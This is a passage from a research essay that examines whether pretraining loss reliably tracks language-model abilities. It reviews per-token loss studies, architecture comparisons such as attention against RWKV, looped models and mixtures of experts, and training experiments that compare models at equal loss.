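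The quantization model doesn't distinguish memorised facts from algorithms, since it counts both as quanta. There is some reason to expect many of the rarest quanta to be isolated facts. One method of addition applies to every sum in the corpus, so its frequency is the total over all of them, while a minor politician's date of birth is useful only where someone mentions it. General reasoning skills could therefore be learned fairly early. Specialised ones may still be rare. Minniti and colleagues give the example of debugging an off-by-one error in a loop, which builds on many skills that are more common.

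Xu and colleagues provide some direct evidence on where improvements occur. They trained two models with 1.4 billion parameters on the same 100 million tokens of web text, but also trained one to predict tokens from partly masked text, which lowered its loss from 3.347 to 3.317. They examined the 0.1% of positions where that model had the greatest advantage. Of these, 62.6% continued a word or part of a word, 16.3% were in non-English or transliterated text, and 11.6% were punctuation. The correct token was often very common, such as "and" or "of", but the context was unusual and made it hard to predict. These contexts included rare names, mixed scripts, broken words and messy web pages.

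None of this looks much like the deep reasoning in Branwen's account. But extreme differences between two models are partly chance. The second model was better by at least 1 nat on 6.6% of tokens and worse by at least 1 nat on 5.4%. The models were also small and trained on little text, so they may have had far more basic skills left to learn than a leading model would. The second model also did better on six of eight benchmark measures, including a gain of 10.2 percentage points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Models can evidently improve on messy contexts and useful tasks together, even if the largest reductions in loss are on text that few people would care about.

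### How a wrong answer can have a low loss

Even a model that predicts almost every token well can fail at a task. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove a version of this for copying strings of zeros and ones. Their theorem applies to decoder-only transformers, which predict each token only from earlier ones, with a class of position encodings that includes most in current use. They assume that the model always outputs its most probable token and that no probability can fall below some small fixed minimum.

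Suppose that such a model correctly copies every opening stretch of some infinite string, always giving the right bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, with γ below one half. Then for any ε > 0 and every sufficiently large length N, there is another string of length N that the model copies wrongly, even though its log-perplexity on that string is below

−ln(1 − γ) + ε.

If the model is completely certain about the original string, γ is zero, and the log-perplexity on the wrongly copied strings approaches zero as they get longer.

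The proof starts by flipping one bit of the original string. An earlier theorem shows that, in a long enough input, changing such a small fraction of the symbols barely changes the model's output probabilities. The model therefore still produces the original string, which is now wrong at the flipped bit. The loss at that bit may be large, but the minimum probability limits it. If the limit were 20 nats, the mistake would add at most 0.2 nats to the average over 100 bits and 0.0002 over 100,000. Veličković and colleagues observed the same pattern in Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model. As they lengthened a string of zeros ending in a 1, the model became less likely to copy the 1, while its log-perplexity approached that for a string of only zeros.

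This isolates the weighting problem, because the decisive token has a weight of 1/N even if it is common in the corpus. But the theorem only establishes that some failures of this kind exist. It doesn't estimate how common they are in ordinary text or show that a corpus average would rank two particular models incorrectly. It also scores each bit given the model's own earlier output, whereas pretraining loss uses the true preceding text.

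Veličković and colleagues identify a separate problem that remains even when there is only one token to predict. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, always with the same confidence 1 − γ, and is right a fraction a of the time. Its log-perplexity is

−a·ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a)·ln γ.

They use this formula to draw iso-perplexity curves, which join combinations of accuracy and confidence with the same perplexity. Four hypothetical models show how the ranking can go wrong:

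| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 0.632 |
| B | 80% | 99% | 0.929 |
| C | 90% | 60% | 0.551 |
| D | 77% | 80% | 0.542 |

Model B is more accurate than A but has a much higher loss, because it assigns nearly all the probability to its answer even when that answer is wrong. At that level of confidence, it would need an accuracy of about 86% to match A's loss. Model D is wrong more than twice as often as C but has a slightly lower loss, because C assigns too little probability to its correct answers. Giving some tokens more weight can't fix this, because the problem arises within the loss on a single token. The loss does measure how well a model's probabilities match its accuracy, which is different from measuring accuracy itself.

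Veličković and colleagues saved many versions of one transformer as it learned to judge whether strings of up to 16 bits contained an odd number of ones. On new strings of similar length, log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so loss predicted accuracy very well. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was +0.31, and the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities. A test corpus drawn from the same sources as the training corpus is more like the short strings, while reasoning problems that are much longer than those in the training corpus, or that take an unfamiliar form, are more like the 128-bit strings.

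## Token-by-token measurements of where loss falls

Whether a lower loss means better reasoning depends on which predictions are still improving. Researchers can measure this directly by recording the loss on each token for two or more models, sorting the tokens into groups, and calculating how much each group contributes to the difference in loss between the models.

### Common words and larger vocabularies

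Kim compared models that differed mainly in vocabulary size, which ranged from 24,000 to 196,000 token types. The main models each had 85 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary, and trained on about 40 billion characters of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. A small vocabulary may split a word that a large one keeps whole, so Kim added up the losses on each word's pieces and compared the models on whole words, using 5 billion characters of held-out text.

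The 2,500 most frequent words make up about 74% of FineWeb-Edu. Even the smallest vocabulary represented nearly all of them as single tokens, so enlarging it mainly added rare token types. The table gives the loss in nats for the smallest vocabulary, then the largest.

| Models | 2,500 most frequent words | 20,000 rarest words | All text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million parameters | 4.07 → 3.98 | 11.18 → 13.40 | 3.179 → 3.136 |
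| 85 million, more training text | 3.85 → 3.74 | 10.20 → 11.79 | 2.991 → 2.941 |
| 450 million parameters | 3.77 → 3.68 | 9.69 → 12.76 | 2.989 → 2.888 |

In the first row, the loss on the rarest words rose by 2.2 nats, so the model typically gave them about a ninth of their former probability. The loss on frequent words fell by less than 0.1 nats, yet the overall average still improved. Critics of loss as a capability index worry about this kind of trade.

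The 2,500 frequent words account for about three quarters of both the text and the total loss, so their average loss per occurrence must be close to the overall 3.2 nats. The higher figure of 4.07 appears to count each word equally, however often it occurs. Multiplying the frequent-word figures by 74% therefore wouldn't give these words' contribution to the overall average.

Kim also looked at model size, using two families of released models and a public list of word counts from the web. Between about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, loss on the 2,500 most frequent words fell by 0.46 nats in the Pythia family and 0.40 in OLMo-2. On the 10,000 rarest words in the list, it fell by only 0.06 and 0.08. Unlike adding vocabulary, adding parameters didn't raise the loss on rare words. But common words still accounted for most of the improvement, both because they occur more often and because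 the loss on each of them fell further.

This result may be compatible with theories in which models learn common skills first and rare ones later, although it seems to conflict with them. Predicting a common word in an unusual context, as in Xu and colleagues' examples, may take a rare skill.

### Why benchmark accuracy rose too

Larger vocabularies also raised accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks. Going from 24,000 to 49,000 token types, for instance, raised average accuracy on four tests of science and everyday knowledge from 54.7% to 55.4%. The gain depended on the extra parameters that came with the larger vocabulary. When Kim shrank the rest of the network to keep the total size about the same, the loss rose to 3.56 and accuracy fell to 50.7%.

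Kim attributes the rise in accuracy to benchmarks using the same common words as the training corpus. The 2,500 most frequent words in FineWeb-Edu make up 76–78% of the text in three of the benchmarks and about 72% in the fourth. The scoring method makes this overlap more important, because a program picks the option to which the base model assigns the highest probability instead of having the model write an answer. The score therefore depends on the same word probabilities that pretraining improves.

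This overlap weakens the critics' case in one respect, because better predictions of common words improved results on tests that people care about, even while predictions of rare words got worse. But it also makes those tests a less independent check on loss. A benchmark that consists mostly of common words and scores a model by their probability shares much of the weighting that critics object to. Tests that depend more on rare words can give a different result. Kim cites earlier work in which a more uneven vocabulary made machine translation worse, and suggests that a few mistranslated rare words can sharply lower a translation score.

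The 2,500 most common words would also make up most of almost any English text, whether or not a model could handle it. Overlap this general can't explain why one training corpus is better for a particular test than another. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, therefore measured the match more finely. If Q(w) is the frequency of word w in a benchmark and P(w) is its frequency in the training corpus, their measure is

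H(Q, P) = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w).

This is the loss per word, in bits, of a predictor that ignores context and always uses the word frequencies of the training corpus. A lower value means a closer match.

Researchers trained models with 400 million to 3.4 billion parameters from scratch on four corpora and tested them on ten benchmarks. On every benchmark, accuracy was higher for corpora whose word frequencies matched the benchmark's more closely. For example, C4, an older collection of web text, matched HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday knowledge, better than two newer collections with better reputations, and it gave higher accuracy on both. This evidence is limited because each benchmark ranks at most four corpora. The corpora also differ in subject and style, which affect both word frequencies and what a model learns.

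A second experiment held the source corpus fixed. Kim and colleagues pooled the words of seven benchmarks and selected the 20% of documents in a corpus that best matched them. They then trained 1.34-billion-parameter models on 70 billion tokens, either from those documents or from a random selection. With the DCLM corpus, training on the matched documents raised average accuracy on the seven benchmarks by about 4.1 percentage points. The gain was still 3.4 points after they removed documents containing benchmark text. With FineWeb-Edu, accuracy rose by 2.7 points on the seven benchmarks but only 0.8 points on four others, and the 0.8-point gain is within the variation between training runs.

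Benchmark scores can therefore rise because the training text became more like the test, with little improvement elsewhere. The experiment doesn't show that word frequencies themselves cause the gain, since documents with similar words also tend to have similar subjects. The measure also ranked the corpora incorrectly on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English. The arithmetic result suggests that familiar words are a poor guide to performance when the answer requires calculation.

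This mostly affects estimates of algorithmic progress that count better data as progress. Two methods trained on the same corpus have the same word match with the benchmarks, so neither gains an advantage from it. But a new corpus could appear to be a large advance only because it resembles the benchmarks more closely.

### Which tokens improve as models grow

Some earlier evidence is more favourable to loss. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) studied OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. All the models used the same tokenizer and training data, and the researchers had 18 to 36 saved versions of each from different points in training. They tracked the perplexity of 102,350 tokens from 50 books, with each token in its original context.

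A line was fitted to each token's perplexity from a chosen point to the end of training. A token was labeled "downward" if its perplexity fell significantly, "upward" if it rose significantly, and "stagnated" if it had no trend and started and ended within 5% of its average. These rules classified only about 60% of the tokens, because the rest fluctuated too much.

Stagnated tokens were mostly prepositions, determiners, punctuation and the later parts of words. Tokens that had stopped improving in a small model had also stopped in larger ones, but many that had stopped in the largest model were still improving in smaller ones. On upward tokens, which the 1.3-billion-parameter model got steadily worse at, larger models first got worse and then improved. Xia and colleagues looked for a pattern in the parts of speech and positions of these tokens but found none.

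Xia and colleagues found that the curves for models of different sizes nearly coincided when plotted against overall perplexity instead of compute. A small model trained for longer and a large model stopped early made similar predictions on the same tokens if they had the same overall perplexity. Average accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks also followed perplexity regardless of model size. We would expect these results if networks learn skills in a fixed order, and a fixed order would strengthen the case for loss as an index.

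Models with equal overall perplexity made similar predictions, but not identical ones. The upward tokens of the 1.3-billion-parameter model behaved differently in that model than in larger ones at the same perplexity. Models with equal perplexity also differed on text that the researchers generated to be likelier under the smallest model than under a much larger one. This text was grammatical but often made little sense, as in "Fortunately, the day wasn't all that great".

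The finding that function words stagnate can be consistent with Kim's result that common words account for most of the improvement, because the 2,500 most common words include many ordinary nouns and verbs. Kim's averages also appear to give "the" no more weight than any of the others. The same word can also stagnate in one context and improve in another.

A larger limitation is that the OPT models differed mainly in size and length of training. Xia and colleagues warned that the relation between perplexity and task performance could be less clear for models with different training data or designs. Researchers compare such models when they estimate algorithmic progress.

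Magnusson and colleagues later varied the training data. They trained six 1-billion-parameter models, each on about 150 billion tokens from a different corpus, with the same vocabulary and other settings. They then ranked the models by perplexity on each of the 16 sources that make up their 546 domains, and compared those rankings with the models' scores on eight benchmarks. No single source predicted scores on all eight. Models with lower perplexity on C4 tended to score higher on HellaSwag (a rank correlation of −0.77) but lower on BoolQ (+0.60). These correlations are noisy because there were only six models and their ranking on a benchmark often changed from one checkpoint to the next. The link between C4 and HellaSwag, however, agrees with what Kim and colleagues found when they compared word frequencies.

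Measuring loss separately by domain also revealed failures that an average over ordinary web text would miss. A model trained only on RefinedWeb, a filtered web corpus, had a perplexity of 21,652 on code in Max, a programming language for music. The three models whose training data included curated sources, such as books and academic papers, improved much more steadily across domains. A filtering method could thus look good when tested on web text while removing whole kinds of writing that a model needs.

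Magnusson and colleagues also sorted losses by token type. For the Pythia model with 7 billion parameters, 5% of the vocabulary, or roughly 2,500 types, accounted for about half the total loss on text from 100 websites. Common types had a lower loss per occurrence, but they occurred so often that they still dominated the total. Kim later reported that the 2,500 most frequent words accounted for almost 70% of the total loss for the larger Pythia models. That study counted whole words and used a different mix of text, so the two figures needn't agree.

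### A large gap in recall behind a small gap in loss

A comparison of network designs gives the clearest case of a rare ability almost disappearing into the average loss. Transformers use attention, which compares each token with every earlier one. This takes a lot of computation on long texts, so researchers have developed designs that need less, including gated convolutions, which combine earlier tokens using fixed filters. Some of these appeared to match attention on overall perplexity. To test this, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, trained 17 attention and gated-convolution models on Gao and colleagues' corpus, the Pile.

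The researchers suspected that the designs using less compute were worse at recalling information from earlier in a text. If an article mentions Tim Rice and later repeats "Tim", a model can predict "Rice" by looking back. No one had labelled the tokens that require this, so the researchers counted a token as a recall token if it completed a pair of tokens that had already appeared in the context and that occurred no more than 1,250 times in the training data. The second condition excluded phrases such as "of the", which a model could have memorised. By this definition, 6.4% of tokens were recall tokens.

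The table gives perplexities for four of the models, with RWKV and Hyena as examples of the cheaper designs.

| Model | Parameters | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 125 million | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 |
| Attention | 360 million | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| Hyena | 358 million | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| RWKV | 351 million | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |

RWKV's overall perplexity was less than 4% higher than that of the attention model of similar size, a loss gap of 0.036 nats. On recall tokens the gap was 0.66 nats, so RWKV typically gave the right token about half as much probability. Recall tokens made up 6.4% of all tokens, so they added 0.042 nats to the overall gap. This is more than the full 0.036 because RWKV was slightly better on the other tokens. Averaged over the gated convolutions, recall tokens accounted for 82% of the gap with attention.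 An attention model with 70 million parameters beat a Hyena model 20 times its size on these tokens.

This could seriously affect a compute multiplier. By Arora and colleagues' count, RWKV needed about 31% less compute than the larger attention model. Interpolating between the two attention models in the table, an attention model with RWKV's overall loss would need about 16% more compute than RWKV. The measured multiplier would be about 1.16 in RWKV's favour, even though RWKV was much worse at recall than an attention model about a third of its size. This estimate is rough, since it uses only two points and every model in the table trained on the same 10 billion tokens, regardless of size. But it suggests that an average can rank a method higher despite a large weakness in one ability.

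Artificial tests of recall had not revealed the problem either. They typically involved recalling one item at a fixed position and used fewer than 50 token types, and gated convolutions could solve them perfectly. Real text often requires several recalls at varying distances, from a vocabulary of many thousands. When Arora and colleagues added a form of attention only at the positions that needed it, the hybrids closed 97.4% of the gap to full attention. This result supports their diagnosis better than the token counts alone, because they changed the suspected cause and the loss fell as they expected.

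Earlier research had linked recall to how well models learn from examples in a prompt, so it matters for more than repeated names. The rule detects only exact repetition, so it misses cases where the text refers to the same thing in different words. It also includes some tokens that a model could have guessed without looking back.

### People lose to small models

People are worse than language models at predicting the next token, which suggests that the task doesn't mostly require the abilities people value. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, used an online game in which 60 participants read passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and guessed each next token before seeing it. Over 18,530 guesses, participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. A model with only 125 million parameters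 did better than every participant. Practice didn't help much, as the seven people who made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%.

Some of the gap came from the unfamiliar way that tokenizers split text. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, which made up 62% of the total. But that filter also removed many rare names, where models may have an advantage because they were trained on so much text.

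A person can be good at guessing the most likely token and still have a high loss, so Shlegeris and colleagues ran a second game to estimate human perplexity. Participants saw two possible next tokens, one from the real text and one from GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), and gave the probability that each was real. The estimated human perplexity was worse than GPT-2 small's. This estimate is much less certain than the first result because it used only 120 passages, participants could choose from just eleven probabilities, and some found the scoring hard to understand. People who are bad at judging probabilities would also get a high perplexity even if they understood the text well.

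The result is hard to reconcile with Branwen's argument about the last few bits, which assumed that people still predicted text much better than GPT-3. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that GPT-2 was worse than people at writing coherent text despite predicting it better. A writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to assign accurate probabilities to all of them, including those that differ only in wording no reader would care about. Matching people on average loss therefore doesn't show that a model reasons as well as they do.

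The remaining loss may still have something to do with reasoning. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that models may have won the games because they store more general knowledge than people, and that a good predictor can still be a poor planner. The games compared averages over all tokens and didn't separate the positions where a person's reasoning might give an advantage. Such positions could be too few to affect the result.

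### Which tokens a task depends on

Per-token measurements can show precisely where loss falls, but the token groups that are easiest to measure don't correspond closely to abilities. Even hard reasoning uses mostly common tokens. In *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2026) found that the 5,000 most frequent tokens made up almost 99% of the text in mathematical reasoning written by a DeepSeek model. A fall in loss on common tokens could therefore come from better reasoning, better grammar or both.

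Their work also suggests that a token's share of the text is a poor measure of its importance. They replaced a model's full vocabulary during reasoning with a smaller learned set, initialised from the most common token types in mathematical text. In one comparison, about 12,000 entries worked best, even though the 5,000 most common types covered nearly all the text. The rarer tokens seem to have been more useful than their frequency would suggest, although the learned entries could change during training and no longer had to match their original tokens.

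Loss on the right answer isn't enough to predict accuracy. In Xia and colleagues' multiple-choice tasks, larger models gave higher probability to both the right and wrong options. Accuracy improved when those probabilities began to separate, which on many tasks happened only late in training. Pretraining loss can't show this separation because it depends only on the probability given to the text that appears.

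To find out which tokens matter for a task, researchers have to change how well a model predicts some of them and then test the model on the task. They can train a model only on selected tokens, or train models by different methods until they reach the same loss and see whether their abilities differ.

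## Training experiments that compare abilities at equal loss

If pretraining loss were a sufficient index of capability, two models with the same loss would have the same abilities even if their training differed. In experiments, whether this holds depends mainly on how much of the training recipe (corpus, tokenizer, architecture and training algorithm) the models share.

### Different sizes, one recipe

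The best-known evidence for loss as a capability index comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models from scratch and tested them on six English and six Chinese tasks, ranging from factual questions to school mathematics.

Three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, were trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The researchers saved a version of each about every 43 billion tokens and plotted its score on every task against its training loss. On each task, the points for all three models fell on the same curve, so a small model late in training and a large one early in training scored about the same if their losses matched. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, each completed a separate run on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Their points also mostly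 fell on shared curves, so the pattern doesn't depend on using unfinished runs.

On eight tasks, scores improved steadily from the start. On MMLU, GSM8K and two similar Chinese tests, scores stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. This threshold remained when Du and colleagues rescored the two multiple-choice exams using the probability of the correct option, and again using the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in all the option probabilities. They rescored the exams because some researchers had argued that such thresholds come from all-or-nothing scoring, which ignores a model's growing confidence in the right answer until the model picks it. The Brier score improved somewhat before the threshold, but no further than 0.75, which a model can get by giving each of four options a probability of one quarter (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²).

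Even within one training recipe, equal drops in loss don't produce equal gains in ability. For example, a drop from 2.6 to 2.3 would produce no visible gain on these exams. But loss still ranked the models correctly, as we would expect if networks learn skills in a fixed order.

This experiment varied only model size and the amount of training text. Every model used the same corpus, tokenizer and architecture, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test other architectures or training algorithms. They also checked their result on Meta's LLaMA models, using losses and scores from published graphs. Most of the LLaMA models followed a single trend, but the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller ones at the same loss during the first tenth of its training. The LLaMA models also shared a recipe, as did the OPT models in which Xia and colleagues had found a similar pattern.

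### Equal loss on artificial languages

Two years earlier, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, had found models with equal loss but different abilities. They generated text from artificial sources, such as a random grammar, so they could calculate the true probability of every token and the lowest possible loss. Their models, with 2 million to 730 million parameters, learned to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. Many came so close to the minimum that their losses barely differed.

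The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations to identify parts of a sentence's grammatical structure. The table compares two networks with the same architecture and 235 million parameters each. It also includes a hypothetical look-up table that represents each sentence by the correct token probabilities.

| Model | Loss | Grammar task A | Grammar task B |
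|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to hurt these tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table had the worst results despite having the lowest possible loss. Larger models did better than smaller ones at almost the same loss, by up to 6.9 percentage points. Accuracy also kept rising when training continued after the loss had levelled off.

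Liu and colleagues explain this by the "flatness" of the solution. Many settings of a network's parameters can give the same minimum loss. Each training step uses a small random sample of text, and because even a perfect model can't predict text with certainty, these samples keep nudging the parameters. They prove, under some assumptions about the shape of the set of minima, that the nudges gradually move the network towards flatter regions, where small changes in the parameters raise the loss less. On a third grammar task, the network with the harmful training was 5.5 points less accurate and was in a region more than twice as sharp (less flat).

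This result is limited evidence about base models, because two models that assign the same probabilities to every text would respond to every prompt in the same way. Their differences would appear only after further training, as in these classifier tests, so the result is more relevant to what post-training can get out of a base model. It also concerns models at the minimum loss, whereas models of natural text still have some reducible loss.

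### Stacked and looped transformers

Later experiments found differences in models of ordinary text. In *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning*, Saunshi, Miryoosefi and colleagues (2024) started with a shallow transformer and deepened it in stages, each time inserting a copy of its middle layers. This "stacking" saves compute because the model is smaller in the early stages. They compared it with ordinary training on the same data, using a mix of text-prediction tasks. Scores are percentages, and the models had a calculator for the math word problems.

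| Model | Loss | Facts from memory | Questions about a passage | Math word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, ordinary | 1.926 | 15.2 | 39.1 | 27.1 |
| 2 billion, stacked | 1.929 | 15.7 | 40.2 | 38.2 |
| 8 billion, ordinary | 1.841 | 21.1 | 39.6 | 34.9 |
| 8 billion, stacked | 1.844 | 21.8 | 40.0 | 43.1 |

Stacking barely changed the loss or the recall of facts, but it greatly improved math scores. The stacked 2-billion-parameter model beat the ordinary 8-billion model on math, although its loss was 0.088 higher than the ordinary 8-billion model's and 0.085 higher than the stacked 8-billion model's. The larger models still recalled facts much better, as their lower loss would suggest.

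A compute multiplier based on loss could greatly understate how much stacking helps with math word problems. At the larger size, stacking made training about 1.26 times as fast, with a slightly worse loss, so the multiplier would be at most 1.26. But stacking helped more on those problems than quadrupling the size of the ordinary model did.

The gains were smaller on harder problems. On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 4.5% to 5.5% without a calculator, or from 12.3% to 15.2% after fine-tuning (further training on example problems). The math scores are also noisy. An older stacking method scored 23.5% with one training schedule and 17.3% with another that reached a lower loss. Simple artificial problems, such as working out the value of a variable copied from another variable, provide more persuasive evidence. After fine-tuning on only 64 examples, the stacked model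 was over 20 points more accurate than the ordinary one.

Stacked layers stay similar throughout training, so the network resembles one that runs the same layers repeatedly. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) tested such "looped" transformers. They proposed that many reasoning problems need a long series of similar steps, which a network can carry out by reusing its parameters, whereas each stored fact takes up parameters of its own. In one toy test, a single layer correctly added 32 three-digit numbers 99.6% of the time when run 12 times, but almost never when run once.

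They then trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens of the Pile, using ordinary next-token prediction.

| Model | Perplexity | Facts from memory | Questions about a passage | Math word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 |
| 12 layers | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 |
| 12 layers, run twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 |
| 24 layers, loop-like | 7.38 | 12.5 | 36.2 | 36.4 |

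The looped model used as much compute as the 24-layer model but had only 12 layers' worth of parameters. Its loss was 0.065 nats higher and it recalled fewer facts, but it did better on math. The last row is a cleaner comparison because the model there matched the ordinary 24-layer model in size, data and loss. It also had 24 layers, but an extra term in its training objective encouraged successive blocks of layers to have similar parameters. It scored 7 points higher on math than the ordinary model.

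Not every version had this advantage. A model that looped only its middle layers had a better perplexity than the one above, at 7.81, but scored 28.3% on math. But on the simple artificial problems, every looped model beat the 24-layer one. Even the model that ran four layers six times, with a perplexity of 8.79, scored 56.9%, compared with 47.5% for the 24-layer model.

### Mixtures of experts

Loss makes mixture-of-experts models look better at reasoning than they are. These models replace part of each layer with many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Adding experts increases the total number of parameters but not the number active on each token, so it lowers the loss with little extra compute. Models that use all their parameters on every token are called dense.

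Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, trained mixture-of-experts and dense models on about 65 billion tokens, with separate collections of models for general text and mathematics. Accuracy on factual questions depended on total parameters, while accuracy on commonsense and mathematics depended more on active parameters. Toy tasks showed the same split. In memorising a phone book, a mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters did better than a dense model with ten times as many. In finding the shortest path through a network of points, adding experts helped little, but widening the model helped consistently. Jelassi and colleagues also prove that, for a related problem, no number of experts can make up for a single-layer model being too narrow.

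However, these comparisons match models by size. When Jelassi and colleagues matched them by perplexity, and therefore by loss, the mixture-of-experts models did better than dense models on factual questions and about as well on reasoning.

In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, using 2 to 16 of them for each token. All the models were trained on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of which were mathematics. As the number of experts grew, training and validation loss kept falling, and so did the loss on answers to HellaSwag and to TriviaQA, a test of facts. On GSM8K, the loss on correct answers fell at first and then rose, and accuracy sometimes got worse too. At equal training loss, models that used more experts per token were better at mathematics.

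Nakamura and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems and, separately, took each model's most common answer from 128 attempts at each question. Both methods raised accuracy, but models with too many experts still did worse. Two programming tests showed a similar reversal when models used a lot of compute per token.

Reasoning was best at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, or roughly 6 billion parameters for this corpus, but Nakamura and colleagues note that more training text might allow more experts without hurting reasoning. Jelassi and colleagues count HellaSwag as a reasoning task, while Nakamura and colleagues count it as memorisation, so the findings on mathematics are clearer than any general claim about reasoning.

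### Training data and architecture

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, asked which parts of a recipe determine how loss on one text relates to loss on another. Using more than 6,000 saved versions of models, they fitted curves of the form

L_y ≈ K·(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y.

Here L_x is the loss on general text and L_y is the loss on correct answers to a task. E_x and E_y are the lowest values of L_x and L_y that a model trained on the given corpus can reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. If two recipes share a curve, models with equal loss on the general text also have equal loss on the task.

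Changing the training corpus moved the curve substantially, changing the tokenizer or architecture moved it slightly, and changing the model size had almost no effect. The table compares Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, a network that reads text by updating a running summary. Each has about 420 million parameters and was trained on roughly 8 billion tokens.

| Model | Training corpus | Mean loss on general text | Mean loss on task answers |
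|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 |

The two Llama models have the same loss on general text, but their average task losses differ by 0.74. MMLU, one of the five tasks, accounts for five-sixths of this gap, with a loss of 2.24 for the FineWeb-Edu model and 5.33 for the C4 model. A difference that large may partly reflect how familiar each model became with the exam format during training. The C4 model was slightly better on HellaSwag and PIQA, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding that C4's word frequencies match those tests more closely. The corpus therefore affected which tasks each model was good at, as well as its average task loss.

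The small effect of architecture seems to conflict with the results for stacking and experts, but the tests were different. Mayilvahanan and colleagues mostly used multiple-choice tests of commonsense and exam knowledge, with no math word problems, and they name stacking as a possible exception. An average over answers could also hide a specific weakness, such as the poor recall that Arora and colleagues found in some designs that need less compute.

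### Recent tests of training algorithms

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that common settings for the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes in a network's parameters, hardly mattered either. They left open whether a new kind of optimizer might matter, and in *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported one that does. It takes a small step on each of several text sources in turn and then uses the total movement as its update, which favours changes that help many sources at once.

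A simplified case shows why this could help without lowering the training loss. Suppose source k has its own best parameter setting θ_k, and its loss at any other setting θ is c + (a/2)·‖θ − θ_k‖². Training on K sources with equal weight leads to the average of their best settings. If those settings have variance σ², then

expected training loss = c + (a/2)(1 − 1/K)σ²

expected loss on a new task = c + (a/2)(1 + 1/K)σ².

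The gap is aσ²/K. A model with a higher c but a smaller σ² can therefore match another model's training loss and do better on new tasks. This assumes that new tasks resemble the training sources. The predicted gap also shrinks as the number of sources grows, so the gap may not fully explain results on a large corpus.

Chen and colleagues trained models with 130 million to 3 billion parameters. At the largest size, their optimizer reached nearly the same pretraining loss as the standard one, and loss on text unlike the training data was only 0.012 lower. Accuracy was 15% higher on the math problems in GSM8K, 8% higher on the harder ones in MATH500, and 4% higher on HumanEval, a programming test.

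Even an ordinary training setting can affect a model's abilities after fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, a 2026 paper, varies only weight decay, which keeps parameters small during training, and then fine-tunes each model on reasoning tasks. Models with lower pretraining loss usually did better, but in three of the five groups, some did worse than models with higher loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues saw no effect of weight decay, but they tested models without fine-tuning. Post-training can also make two versions of one base model reason very differently.

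Other recent work gives more support to loss as a measure of ability. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares ordinary training with seven ways of altering a limited training text, using models with 150 million parameters. All seven improved average accuracy on five benchmarks, and lower loss generally meant higher accuracy, though the rankings by loss and accuracy didn't match exactly. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that loss on task answers loosely follows validation loss in models with up to 1 billion active parameters. But accuracy was near chance on every task except HellaSwag, so models this small are a poor test of whether equal loss means equal reasoning.

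### Why the results differ

Most of these findings are compatible, because the experiments vary different things. When only model size and the amount of text change, loss predicts abilities well, so it is a reasonable way to forecast what a larger run of the same training recipe will achieve. Algorithmic progress consists of changes to the recipe, and the evidence gives much less support for relying on loss to predict abilities across those changes.

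Loss also erred in both directions, understating the gains in mathematics from stacking and looping and overstating the benefit of adding experts in Nakamura and colleagues' models. These errors might partly cancel in an average over many methods, but developers don't choose methods at random. Nakamura and colleagues describe mixtures of experts as standard in leading models, while Saunshi and colleagues say that worse perplexity is the main reason researchers have ignored looped models for language modelling. Developers who select methods by loss may reject some that would have improved reasoning more than the ones they adopt.

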